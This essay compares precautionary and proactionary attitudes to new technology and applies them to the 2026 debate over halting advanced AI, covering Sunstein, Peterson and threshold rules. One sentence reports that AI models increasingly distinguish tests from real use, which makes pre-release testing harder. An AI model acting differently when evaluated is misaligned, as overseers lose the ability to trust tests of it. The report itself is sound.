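# Precautionary and proactionary attitudes to new technology, and the dispute over halting AI

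## What a default under unknown risk is

The precautionary principle and the proactionary principle are opposite rules for deciding what to do with a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The 2026 dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) is about the same decision. Halt advocates want to stop or pause the development of the most capable AI, or of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. One of them, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, joined a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025 (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban it (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, release from Sanders's office). Accelerationists want companies to develop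 AI as fast as possible and oppose most restrictions on it. *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), a guide by the news agency AFP, names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as typical accelerationists. Andreessen's firm helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the committee aimed to discourage AI regulation.

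Many people fit neither description. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides, and Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts six factions in American politics alone. Labels can also mislead. eNCA's list puts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, among the "doomers", yet he calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes that passage and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, counts as a halt advocate, but Amodei does not.

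Everyone in this dispute acts under deep uncertainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study in international law, places extinction caused by AI among the risks where scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. It is a novel risk, meaning a possible harm with no track record from which to estimate its probability. An insurer can price a car crash because millions of cars have crashed, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to draw on. Forecasts of the technology vary just as widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. It adds that testing a model before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls anyone with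 more than medium confidence about where AI is heading "totally crazy" in his post *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026).

A default is what people do with a technology while its risks are unknown, which is either to allow it or to hold it back. Each default gives one side the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence, and that side loses if its evidence falls short. In a criminal trial, for example, the prosecution bears the burden, and if it proves too little, the defendant goes free without having to prove anything. The precautionary principle holds that lack of proof of harm is no reason to withhold protective measures, and its strong versions require the innovator to prove safety. The proactionary principle, which Max More wrote in 2004, puts freedom to innovate first and requires those who propose restrictions to justify them. More is a transhumanist, someone who hopes to use technology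 to take human beings past their present biological limits.

A default is weaker than a ban because it yields to evidence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of the October 2025 statement, whose signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denies that this is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell has a point, since a prohibition with a condition for lifting it is a default of holding back, with the burden of proof on the developers. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would outlaw superintelligence permanently. Only its proposed pause on other advanced AI is a default,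 because the pause would end once a new federal regulator has clear rules and a review process.

### Two ways to be wrong

People can make two mistakes with a new technology. They can allow one that turns out to be harmful, or hold back one that would have turned out to be beneficial.

| | The technology would prove harmful | The technology would prove beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| People allow it | Wrongful permission: the harm happens | The benefit arrives |
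| People hold it back | They avoid the harm | Wrongful restriction: they lose the benefit |

No default avoids both harm and lost benefits. A society that allows every technology until someone proves it harmful loses no benefits to mistaken restrictions, but it suffers every harm that its scientists failed to prove in time. If it instead holds back every technology until someone proves it safe, it avoids those harms but loses the benefits of technologies that nobody could prove safe. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious damage.

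Better evidence would reduce both kinds of error at once. But such evidence is often scarce, and then the only choice is how many errors of one kind to accept in exchange for fewer of the other. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) applies this reasoning, which comes from the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, to building AI that shares human aims. The error to fear there is a false positive, where researchers believe they have built such a system but have built a dangerous one. They can make this less likely by rejecting more designs, but they will also reject some that would have worked.

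People in the AI dispute fear different errors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, fears wrongly allowing development. He holds that anyone who keeps building a thing that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason", which puts the burden of proof on the builders. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, takes the opposite view, that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to human existence.

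The usual case for caution is that people can lift a restriction later but cannot undo an extinction. wolajacy disputes the first claim, arguing that progress in AI depends on a flow of investment and that investors may not come back once a pause breaks the momentum, so a temporary halt could become a very long one. If that is right, a wrongful restriction can also be close to permanent. But this is a forecast about markets, and a halt advocate can reject it without caring any less about the benefits of AI.

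### A threshold for allowing

A simple rule makes the trade between the errors exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out a good deal.

Let p be the probability that a technology proves harmful, H the size of the harm if it does, and B the size of the benefit if it does not. Let λ be the error weight: how much more heavily a person counts the harm from wrongly allowing a technology than the benefit lost by wrongly restricting it. Allowing the technology carries an expected harm of pH, which the person multiplies by λ. Holding it back forfeits an expected benefit of (1 − p)B. So the person allows the technology when

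λpH < (1 − p)B

and, solving for p, when

p < B / (B + λH).

The right-hand side is a threshold for p, below which the person allows the technology and above which they restrict it. If the possible harm is nine times the possible benefit (B = 1 and H = 9), someone who weighs the two errors equally (λ = 1) has a threshold of 1/10, or 10%. A cautious person with λ = 9 has a threshold of 1/82, about 1.2%, and a permissive person with λ = 1/9 has a threshold of 50%. All three agree about the size of the harm and the benefit, and they could look at the same evidence and agree about p as well. But if p were 5%, the cautious person would still restrict the technology while the other two allowed it.

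Nobody has a single value for p when a risk is novel. Suppose the evidence only narrows it to between 2% and 30%. The permissive person can decide without more evidence because the whole range lies below their threshold of 50%, and so can the cautious person, because it lies above their threshold of 1.2%. For the person with λ = 1, the threshold of 10% falls inside the range, so the rule gives no answer. A default settles the cases that the evidence leaves open, and a wider range leaves more of them open.

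Ruin, a loss from which no recovery is possible, lowers both thresholds sharply. If H is a million times B, the permissive person's threshold is about 1 in 111,000 and the cautious person's is about 1 in 9 million, so both will restrict at any probability that people seriously argue about. Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserves precaution for such cases, where the harm spreads through a whole system and may be total and irreversible. Anyone who wants to allow AI while accepting that it could cause ruin must therefore put p extremely low or argue, as wolajacy does, that the benefit is of the same order as the harm.

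### Belief and temperament

In the rule, p stands for belief and λ for temperament, meaning a person's lasting preference for one default across technologies, independent of their beliefs about any particular one. Although the rule separates the two, they are hard to tell apart in a real person because neither can be inferred from a verdict.

With B still at 1 and H at 9, two people can both want to restrict a technology for different reasons. Anna thinks harm is unlikely, at p = 5%, but has an error weight of 9. Her weighted expected harm is 9 × 0.05 × 9 = 4.05, against an expected benefit of 0.95. Ben thinks harm is much more likely, at 20%, and weighs the errors equally. His expected harm is 1.8, against an expected benefit of 0.8. If new evidence lowered both estimates to 3%, Ben would change his mind and Anna would not, because 3% is below his threshold of 10% but above hers of 1.2%.

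Comparing one person's verdicts on several technologies can help separate temperament from belief. If Anna and Ben both put the danger of a new crop, a new drug and a new reactor at 3%, with harms and benefits in the same proportion as before, Anna will restrict all three and Ben will allow them. A pattern like Anna's points to temperament, while someone who is relaxed about crops, drugs and reactors and alarmed only by AI probably has a particular belief about AI. But we also need to know the person's probabilities, because a pessimist with λ = 1 who believes that nearly every new technology is dangerous will restrict as often as Anna does.

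Other differences between people can look like differences in temperament. The rule contains λ and H only as a product, so a person with λ = 1 who thinks the harm is 81 times the benefit has exactly Anna's threshold. That person may be counting future generations among the victims. The rule also assumes that holding back prevents the harm. If a rival will build the same technology anyway, and nine times out of ten the harm would then happen regardless, holding back prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. If the benefit forgone stays the same, the threshold for someone with λ = 1 then rises from 10% to about 53%, much as it would if that person had a more permissive temperament.

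That belief matters a great deal in the arguments of 2026. Amodei's reasons against a pause, as Lifland quotes them, are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. In the rule's terms, these concern rivals, B and p. Lifland replies that the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that safety would take, so the United States should pause and try to negotiate an international deal. In these arguments, neither of them mentions a general attitude to new technology, but people do not usually announce their temperament, and a person with a strong one may pick beliefs to suit it.

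Vitalik Buterin also explains people's attitudes to AI by their beliefs about what it will do. He says those who expect it to be "only" another industrial revolution naturally want all of humanity to share it, while those who think superintelligence could destroy the world within three years are naturally appalled that anyone is still building it. This is plausible as a description, but it doesn't explain why people form such different beliefs from the same evidence. People also don't always reach the verdict expected of their camp. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues for a slower pace on accelerationist grounds, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Some people also have money at stake. eNCA notes that accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology's success, while accelerationists accuse their opponents of fronting for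 companies that want regulation to crush competitors.

### Arguments that assume their conclusion

To beg the question is to rest an argument on a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant. Suppose someone argues that nobody may build a technology until its makers have proved it safe, that the makers of AI have not proved it safe, and that they must therefore stop. The argument is valid, but an accelerationist rejects the first premise, which is the point in dispute. The opposite argument has the same flaw. It holds that nobody may restrict a technology until someone has proved it harmful, that nobody has proved AI harmful, and that governments must therefore leave it alone.

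Real arguments come close to this. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) says that sceptics "need to realize" that developers must show safety, and that safety researchers need not show danger. That sentence gives a sceptic who starts from the freedom to innovate no reason to agree. The paper also makes a better argument, that complete proof is unlikely in some domains and that the possible loss is existential. An opponent can weigh this argument without first accepting a precautionary default, because it concerns the size of H and the limits of evidence.

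The choice of λ in the threshold rule can be an unstated assumption. At p = 5%, with B = 1 and H = 9, a person with λ = 1 allows the technology and a person with λ = 9 restricts it. If the second person offers the calculation to the first as proof that restriction is right, the proof depends entirely on a value of λ that the first person never agreed to.

Two questions follow. The first is whether halt advocates and accelerationists have different stable preferences about defaults, or differ mainly in what they believe about AI. The second is whether either the precautionary or the proactionary principle can be stated in a form that an opponent could accept without first conceding the case.

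## The precautionary principle and the charge that it forbids everything, 1970s to 2006

The precautionary principle began as a rule about pollution. In the mid-1970s West Germany based its environmental policy on the *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("principle of precaution"), and its lawmakers banned some substances they suspected of damaging forests and seas while the evidence was still inconclusive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of the harm that waiting for proof can cause. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved a causal link with lung disease, and by the time scientists established one, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

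### From West Germany to the European Commission

In 1982 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this was apparently the first international recognition of the principle. Under the charter's strict wording, "the activities should not proceed" where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects.

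Ministers at two conferences on protecting the North Sea dealt with a narrower problem, the discharge of dangerous substances. In London in 1987 they accepted that they might have to control the worst of these before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act against persistent, toxic substances that build up in living things "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Read literally, the 1990 wording goes further than the 1987 wording, since it calls for action with no evidence of a causal link rather than with imperfect evidence.

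Governments chose a milder version of the principle at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), they may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as their reason for postponing cost-effective measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". They may still postpone a measure because it costs too much for what it achieves.

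About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe wrote the Wingspread statement in January 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. They called for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to human health or the environment, serious or not, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They wrote that whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". They also wanted an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

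The European Union's treaty already based environmental policy on the precautionary principle but did not define it. In 1998 the European Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to the ban on exports of British beef during the mad cow disease crisis. It held that EU institutions may act to protect human health before the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) tried to set out a procedure for officials to follow when using this freedom. It was also meant to stop governments from using precaution as a pretext for protecting their own industries.

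Under the Commission's guidelines, officials first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as completely as they can. They may invoke the principle only if this evaluation cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. They should take account of a warning that only a minority of scientists support, provided that the minority is credible and reputable. Politicians then decide whether to act, and may legitimately decide not to. If they do act, they can choose anything from funding research to a total ban, but the measure must be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures and based on a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and not acting. It must also stay open to review, and how long it lasts depends on the progress of science rather than a fixed date.

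The burden of proof depends on the type of product. Companies must show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. The Commission allowed officials to shift the burden to a producer in particular cases but refused to make this a general rule.

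| Text | Harm that triggers the rule | Evidence needed | Action that follows | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea, 1987 | Possible damage from the most dangerous substances | Less than clear proof of a causal link | Controls on discharges, where necessary | Text is silent |
| North Sea, 1990 | Possible damage from persistent, toxic substances that accumulate | None that proves a causal link | Action to avoid the damage | Text is silent |
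| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty | Text is silent |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Less than full proof of cause and effect | Precautionary measures | Whoever proposes the activity |
| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects beyond the level of protection that the EU has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, or none | Producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives; otherwise case by case |

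### Weak and strong versions

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that every version has the same three parts. The damage condition specifies which harms count. The knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence must be that the activity leads to the harm. The remedy is what should be done if an activity meets both conditions. Versions differ in how they define these parts. The Rio version required the damage to be serious or irreversible, while the Wingspread version covered any harm.

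The burden of proof is not a separate part of this scheme, but it changes the knowledge condition. If a company must prove its product safe, regulators can apply the remedy whenever that proof is missing, even if they have little evidence of danger. How strict this is depends on what the company must prove. Many products can be shown to carry no appreciable risk, but no company can prove that its product could never do harm.

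Manson called the most extreme version of the three-part form the "catastrophe principle". According to *Final paper for PHIL321*, a university course paper, the damage in this version is a catastrophe, the knowledge condition is a mere possibility that the activity will cause one, and the remedy is a ban. Manson called this version self-defeating but did not say the same of the three-part form in general.

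The principle has been stated in so many ways that critics complain it is too vague to use. In *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) answer this objection first, replying that anyone can make the principle precise by specifying four things: the type of threat, the level of evidence, the type of action, and whether the action is compulsory or merely permitted. They admit that few official texts do this. One exception they mention is a 1985 Swedish law on chemicals, which required a "reasonable scientific foundation" before officials took precautions. They also admit that rival rules have an advantage, because court cases and guidance documents settle what those rules mean.

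Sandin and colleagues also distinguish principles about argument from principles about action. Rio's belongs to the first kind because it only rules out a bad argument, that nobody should act until the proof is complete. Wingspread's belongs to the second kind because it tells people to take measures. Sunstein prefers to speak of a continuum from weak to strong, and borrows four points on it from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart:

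- Uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm should not stop a government from regulating.
- Regulators should add a margin of safety and keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- If an activity might do substantial harm, its operators must use the best available technology unless they show that it presents no appreciable risk.
- If an activity might do substantial harm, the government should prohibit it unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk.

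Some environmentalists have gone at least as far as the last of these. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that when an activity could cause significant damage and the science is uncertain, it should be prevented until evidence shows "that the damage will not occur".

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the principle. People buy smoke alarms and fasten seat belts without proof that they will have a fire or a crash, and governments can reasonably take similar precautions. Not everyone follows even a weak version, though some critics call it trivial on the assumption that everyone does. Sunstein cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no one should take economically costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" that it is a problem, and he recalls that scientific doubt held back the public health movement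 against tobacco. A weak version therefore has some content, but it does not set a default, so a government can accept it and still allow a technology for any reason other than a lack of proof of harm.

The weak and strong versions of the principle can be compared using the previous section's threshold rule, which restricts a technology once the probability of harm p passes a certain level. Under the weak version, p can justify a restriction even when it is below 100%, and a person with any error weight λ can agree with that. The strong version restricts at almost any p above zero, whatever the benefit, which amounts to an enormous λ. Sunstein attacks this strong version.

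### The paralysis argument

In Sunstein's target version, governments must regulate wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even on speculative evidence and at high economic cost. A claim of risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility. Sunstein repeats the attack in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005). It doesn't accuse the principle of being too cautious. The complaint is that the principle "leads in no direction at all", and the argument runs as follows:

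1. Governments must not take any course that carries a possible risk to health, safety or the environment.
2. Allowing a new technology carries such a risk, so they must not allow it.
3. Restricting the technology also carries such a risk, because people may lose its protection, turn to something worse or pay for the restriction with their health.
4. So governments must not restrict it either.
5. A partial restriction carries some of both risks, and the principle rules it out as well.

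Drug approval is the best-known case. A regulator that demands long trials protects patients from inadequately tested drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them, a cost that critics call the "drug lag". Suppose that a regulator suspects, on thin evidence, that a new heart drug has a fatal side effect, and that three more years of trials would settle the question. If the side effect is real, selling the drug during those years will cause 600 more deaths than it prevents. If it isn't, withholding the drug will cost the lives of 300 patients whom it would have saved. (The numbers are invented.)

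The strong principle forbids selling the drug, because selling it might kill 600 people. But it also forbids withholding the drug, because that might kill 300. It forbids selling to half the patients too, since the drug might kill 300 people and the lack of it might kill 150. The principle rules out every option because it forbids any choice that might cause harm, however small or unlikely the harm.

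Under the threshold rule, with a harm of 600 and a benefit of 300, a regulator who weighs the two errors equally should allow the drug if the probability of the side effect is below 300/900, or one in three. A cautious regulator with λ = 9 should allow it if the probability is below 300/5,700, or about 5%. So a regulator can be very cautious about drugs without contradiction. The contradiction arises when a rule forbids every possible harm and both options carry one.

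Sunstein finds this situation nearly everywhere. Banning genetically modified crops may prevent ecological damage, but it may deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier food. Banning nuclear power would probably increase coal use, and the substitutes for asbestos carry risks of their own. Ground-level ozone harms health but may prevent some cataracts and skin cancers, so the principle seems to require both strict limits on ozone and no limits.

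Expensive regulation can also endanger health by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to die younger. Sunstein cites studies that estimate one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that a regulation costs. A proposal to tighten the US limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year. At those rates, it would have caused about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. The old limit might have been killing more than a hundred people a year, but the new one might have saved as few as six. Sunstein does not endorse any of these rates, and researchers dispute whether regulatory costs cause deaths. A possible link is enough for the argument, because the strong principle applies even to harms that are only possible.

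### Replies to the paralysis argument

Manson had already made a similar objection in 1999, that any action might have catastrophic consequences nobody foresees. Taking a day off might set off a chain of events that ends in a world war, and so might going to work. Sandin and colleagues treat this as part of the charge that the principle is absolutist, forcing people to attend to absurdly unlikely dangers. They answer that they know of no authoritative version that demands precautions without particular evidence of a hazard. They also suggest a *de minimis* rule for ignoring any risk below some very low probability. Their example is an imaginary food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives each consumer a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of cancer over a lifetime. If eight billion people ate it all their lives, the expected number of cancers would be less than a billionth of one.

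This answer works well for far-fetched catastrophes but not for Sunstein's cases. The risk of the heart drug's side effect and the risk of deaths from withholding it are both well above any sensible cut-off, and there is specific evidence for each. Both risks therefore remain after the regulator discards the negligible ones, and a strong principle still forbids both approving the drug and withholding it.

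Sunstein's argument also resembles the third charge that Sandin and colleagues discuss, that precaution against one danger creates others. They attribute the problem to taking too narrow a view, which they say can mislead any decision rule, including one that maximises expected benefit. A regulator who considers only poisoning will ban a pesticide, but one who also considers crop failure and famine may not. Their remedy is to apply the precautionary principle to precautionary measures as well. A regulator who maximises expected benefit can add the risk of famine to the calculation and get a better answer, but one who follows the strong principle must then forbid both the pesticide and the ban on it. The remedy therefore works only for a version of the principle that can compare the two dangers.

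The economist Alan Randall gave a different reply in 2011, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says Sunstein tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most official versions require a serious threat, and in many historical cases the harm from leaving an activity unregulated was much greater than the harm from regulating it. The first point is fair, and it defends the Rio Declaration and the European Commission's guidelines against Sunstein's objection. The second seems weaker when used to defend a strong version, because choosing the smaller of two unequal risks requires a principle that weighs them. Sunstein accepts that supporters can amend the principle to do this, but says it then increasingly resembles an ordinary comparison of health benefits and costs.

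A defender can also try to break the tie by treating the two kinds of death differently. The philosopher Stephen John has argued that a government's duty not to harm its people outweighs its duty to do them good, so it is worse for a regulatory decision to cause harm than to forgo a benefit. If so, the 600 people whom the heart drug might kill count for more than the 300 whom it might have saved, and the regulator should withhold it. But this doesn't help when the restriction itself causes harm. In one of Sunstein's examples, an arsenic limit is so expensive that water companies close, and people drink from more contaminated private wells instead. A defender of innovation also has no reason to grant John's premise. Someone who thinks a death from a missing drug is as bad as a death from a dangerous one will say that his argument assumes a precautionary default.

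### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Even if the strong principle forbids everything, many people find it useful. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. A person who sees the danger of a modified crop but overlooks the hunger it might relieve will find the principle clear. Sunstein draws on behavioural economics to give five reasons for this selective attention.

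The first is loss aversion. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and in experiments those who had just received a coffee mug valued it much more highly than those who had not. So they notice what a new technology might take away more than what it might bring. Many also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. People judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, so they worry more about air travel than heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Finally, they consider one problem at a time and overlook a regulation's effects elsewhere.

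Sunstein also points out that countries apply precaution unevenly. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. European governments have been wary of genetically modified food, and American ones of additives that cause cancer. American workplace safety rules are far more precautionary than Sweden's. Sunstein considers this unevenness unavoidable, because "no society can be highly precautionary with respect to all risks".

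Nobody can be cautious about everything, but a person can consistently be more cautious about new things than about familiar ones, because that preference concerns only one class of risks. It would be a mistake to infer such a temperament from a single case. Europe's caution over beef hormones, for example, was a poor guide to its caution over blood donations.

Biases also affect people who dislike regulation. Sunstein concedes that officials neglect risks far in the future, and that people are unrealistically optimistic and play down dangers to spare themselves anxiety. Supporters of the principle can therefore defend it as a corrective. Sunstein replies that the interests of those who would benefit from a technology, such as the people modified crops would feed, may be just as neglected. Psychology can explain why people who invoke the principle get a definite answer from it, but whether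 that answer is right depends on the technology's risks.

### Holm and Harris on discovery

In *Precautionary principle stifles discovery*, a 1999 letter to *Nature*, the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris argued that a strict precautionary rule would block the research needed to find out whether a technology is dangerous. Uncertainty is greatest before anyone has built the technology, so the rule would have stopped researchers before they could make the first genetically modified plant and collect data on its safety. It would also block every later stage of research, because the evidence from one stage never completely rules out harm at the next.

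Unlike Sunstein's paralysis argument, which concerns the risks of a restriction, this one concerns what people can learn under it. A default that prevents anyone from gathering evidence becomes a permanent ban, even if its supporters want to lift it. In the heart drug example, a rule that stopped trials as well as sales would leave the regulator as uncertain after three years as at the start.

But the argument works only if the remedy covers research. Under the European Commission's guidelines, regulators may not authorise a substance whose risk to health they cannot evaluate, "unless exceptionally for test purposes", and scientists should keep working towards a fuller assessment while a restriction lasts. Under world trade rules, a country that restricts a food import on insufficient evidence must likewise seek more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Drug regulation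 has long followed this pattern, with trials on a limited number of patients before general sale. The pattern is harder to follow when the research is itself the dangerous step, since there may be no small, safe test. Holm and Harris would have a stronger case there, but so would their opponents, because a laboratory accident could cause the harm the opponents fear.

In a 2002 article, Harris and Holm also criticised a precautionary rule about belief, under which people give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. They warned that applying this rule systematically would distort a person's picture of the world. Later defenders answer that science and regulation have different aims, and that a regulator can act on less evidence without believing anything false. Max More also made six objections to the principle in 2004 and 2005, as part of his case for a proactionary alternative.

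### Peterson's theorem

Martin Peterson, who had co-written the defence by Sandin and colleagues, published a formal argument against the principle four years later, in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). Sunstein argues that a strong principle conflicts with itself, while Peterson argues that the principle conflicts with other rules that a rational person should follow. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) explains and disputes Peterson's theorem.

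Peterson considers someone who has to choose between several acts. This person knows what the possible outcomes are but can describe their likelihood only in words, such as "extremely likely" or "not very likely". Some outcomes are "fatal", which here means bad enough to call for precaution. The more general of Peterson's two theorems states that four conditions cannot all be true:

- **Precaution:** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the person should prefer the other act. This applies only when the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
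- **The Archimedean condition:** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- **Dominance:** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the state of the world, the person does not prefer the other.
- **Total order:** The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings do not contradict each other or run in a circle.

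Boyer-Kassem adapts a numerical example from the philosopher Daniel Steel to illustrate the Archimedean condition. The example, in which two acts have the same four possible results with different probabilities, also shows where the conflict lies.

| | Gain of 10 | Gain of 5 | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Act B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Suppose that only the loss of 10 is fatal. Compared with A, act B has a smaller chance of the best result, which lowers its average by 0.5, and a smaller chance of the worst, which raises it by 0.5. The two changes cancel out, so someone who accepts this exchange ranks the acts as equal. But B is ten percentage points less likely to be fatal. If ten points is enough to matter, the precaution condition requires the same person to prefer B, which contradicts ranking the two as equal. Peterson's proof is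 more general and does not depend on these numbers, but the contradiction arises in the same way, because the Archimedean condition allows a better chance of a good result to offset a higher risk of a fatal one and the precaution condition does not.

Peterson considers the other three conditions reasonable, concludes that precaution is the faulty one, and says people should not use the principle to choose between acts. It could still guide what they believe, or set general requirements for how they decide.

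One of Boyer-Kassem's three objections is that the theorem applies only when people know all the possible outcomes, although precaution may matter most when they don't. For example, nobody who approved the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had listed that damage as a possible outcome. This objection limits where the theorem applies but doesn't refute it.

Another objection is that supporters of precaution have no reason to accept the Archimedean condition. Peterson describes the intuition behind the principle as the view that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Someone who holds this view rejects the Archimedean condition, under which ordinary gains can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem is right that this makes the contradiction unsurprising, and the theorem comes close to begging the question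 against a convinced supporter. But a supporter who rejects the condition must also accept that no improvement in ordinary life, however large, could justify a noticeable increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. Many people would find that harder to believe than the Archimedean condition.

Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution condition misrepresents the principle, because it compares only the most likely route to disaster under each act. Suppose that a nuclear plant is leaking and its managers can try one of two repairs. The first would kill the repair crew if any of five devices exploded, each with a probability of about 4%. The second would kill them in only one situation, which has a probability of 10%. (The percentages are added here for illustration.) The first repair is fatal about 20% of the time and the second 10%, so any cautious person would choose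 the second. Peterson's condition favors the first because it compares 4% with 10%. This flaw is serious because, according to Boyer-Kassem, the proof depends on that narrow comparison.

Peterson replied to the objections, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) defended them in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. More recently, the philosopher Rush Stewart showed in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* that similar impossibility results hold even if people cannot rank every pair of acts and the Archimedean condition is much weaker. His work directly answers the complaint that Peterson assumes any outcome can be traded off against others. It makes the theorem harder to dismiss, although supporters of the precautionary principle can reject the weaker condition too.

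### Charges that apply only to strong versions

Two of the five charges that Sandin and colleagues discuss apply to every version of the principle, but they apply equally to its rivals. The principle is a value judgement, as critics say, but so is the view that nobody should take precautions until the scientific proof is complete. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad each mistake would be. Scientists usually take more care to avoid reporting an effect that doesn't exist than to avoid missing one that does, but for a regulator, believing a highly toxic substance to be harmless may be the worse mistake. Critics also call the principle unscientific, which it would be if it contradicted science. But two regulators can agree on what the same studies show and differ only in how much evidence they want before they act.

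Both weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle are vague until someone specifies the harm, the evidence and the action. Critics also call the weak versions trivial, which is an exaggeration, because people have often used a lack of proof as a reason to delay action.

The paralysis argument applies only to strong versions of the principle in which a merely possible harm is enough for a prohibition and the harms of restriction count too. It doesn't apply to Principle 15, which doesn't require governments to avoid every risk, or to the European Commission's guidelines, under which officials compare the costs of acting and not acting. It applies fully to the Wingspread statement if proving safety means proving that no harm is possible. If reasonable evidence is enough, the statement may escape the argument, particularly since it also calls for an examination of the alternatives.

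The charge about discovery likewise holds only where precaution extends to the research that could settle the question. Peterson's theorem concerns versions that rank acts by their chance of a fatal outcome, so it does not apply to Principle 15. Even against the stronger versions, it depends on conditions that their supporters can reject. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the Precautionary Principle against Three Criticisms*, concludes that vagueness, incoherence and adverse effects are not grounds for abandoning the principle as a whole. That seems right, but anyone who wants a strong default of holding back still has to say which harms count and how to weigh them against the harms of restriction. Stephen Gardiner, Steel, Nassim Taleb and later Sunstein all tried to do this by confining precaution to special kinds of harm or uncertainty.

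## The text of the proactionary principle, 2004 to 2005

The philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle after the Vital Progress Summit, an online conference that the Extropy Institute ran from 15 to 29 February 2004. More had co-founded the institute for transhumanists who called themselves Extropians and expected science to extend human life indefinitely. More (2003), in *Principles of Extropy*, defined extropy as a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve, and used the word as a metaphor for everything that helps people flourish.

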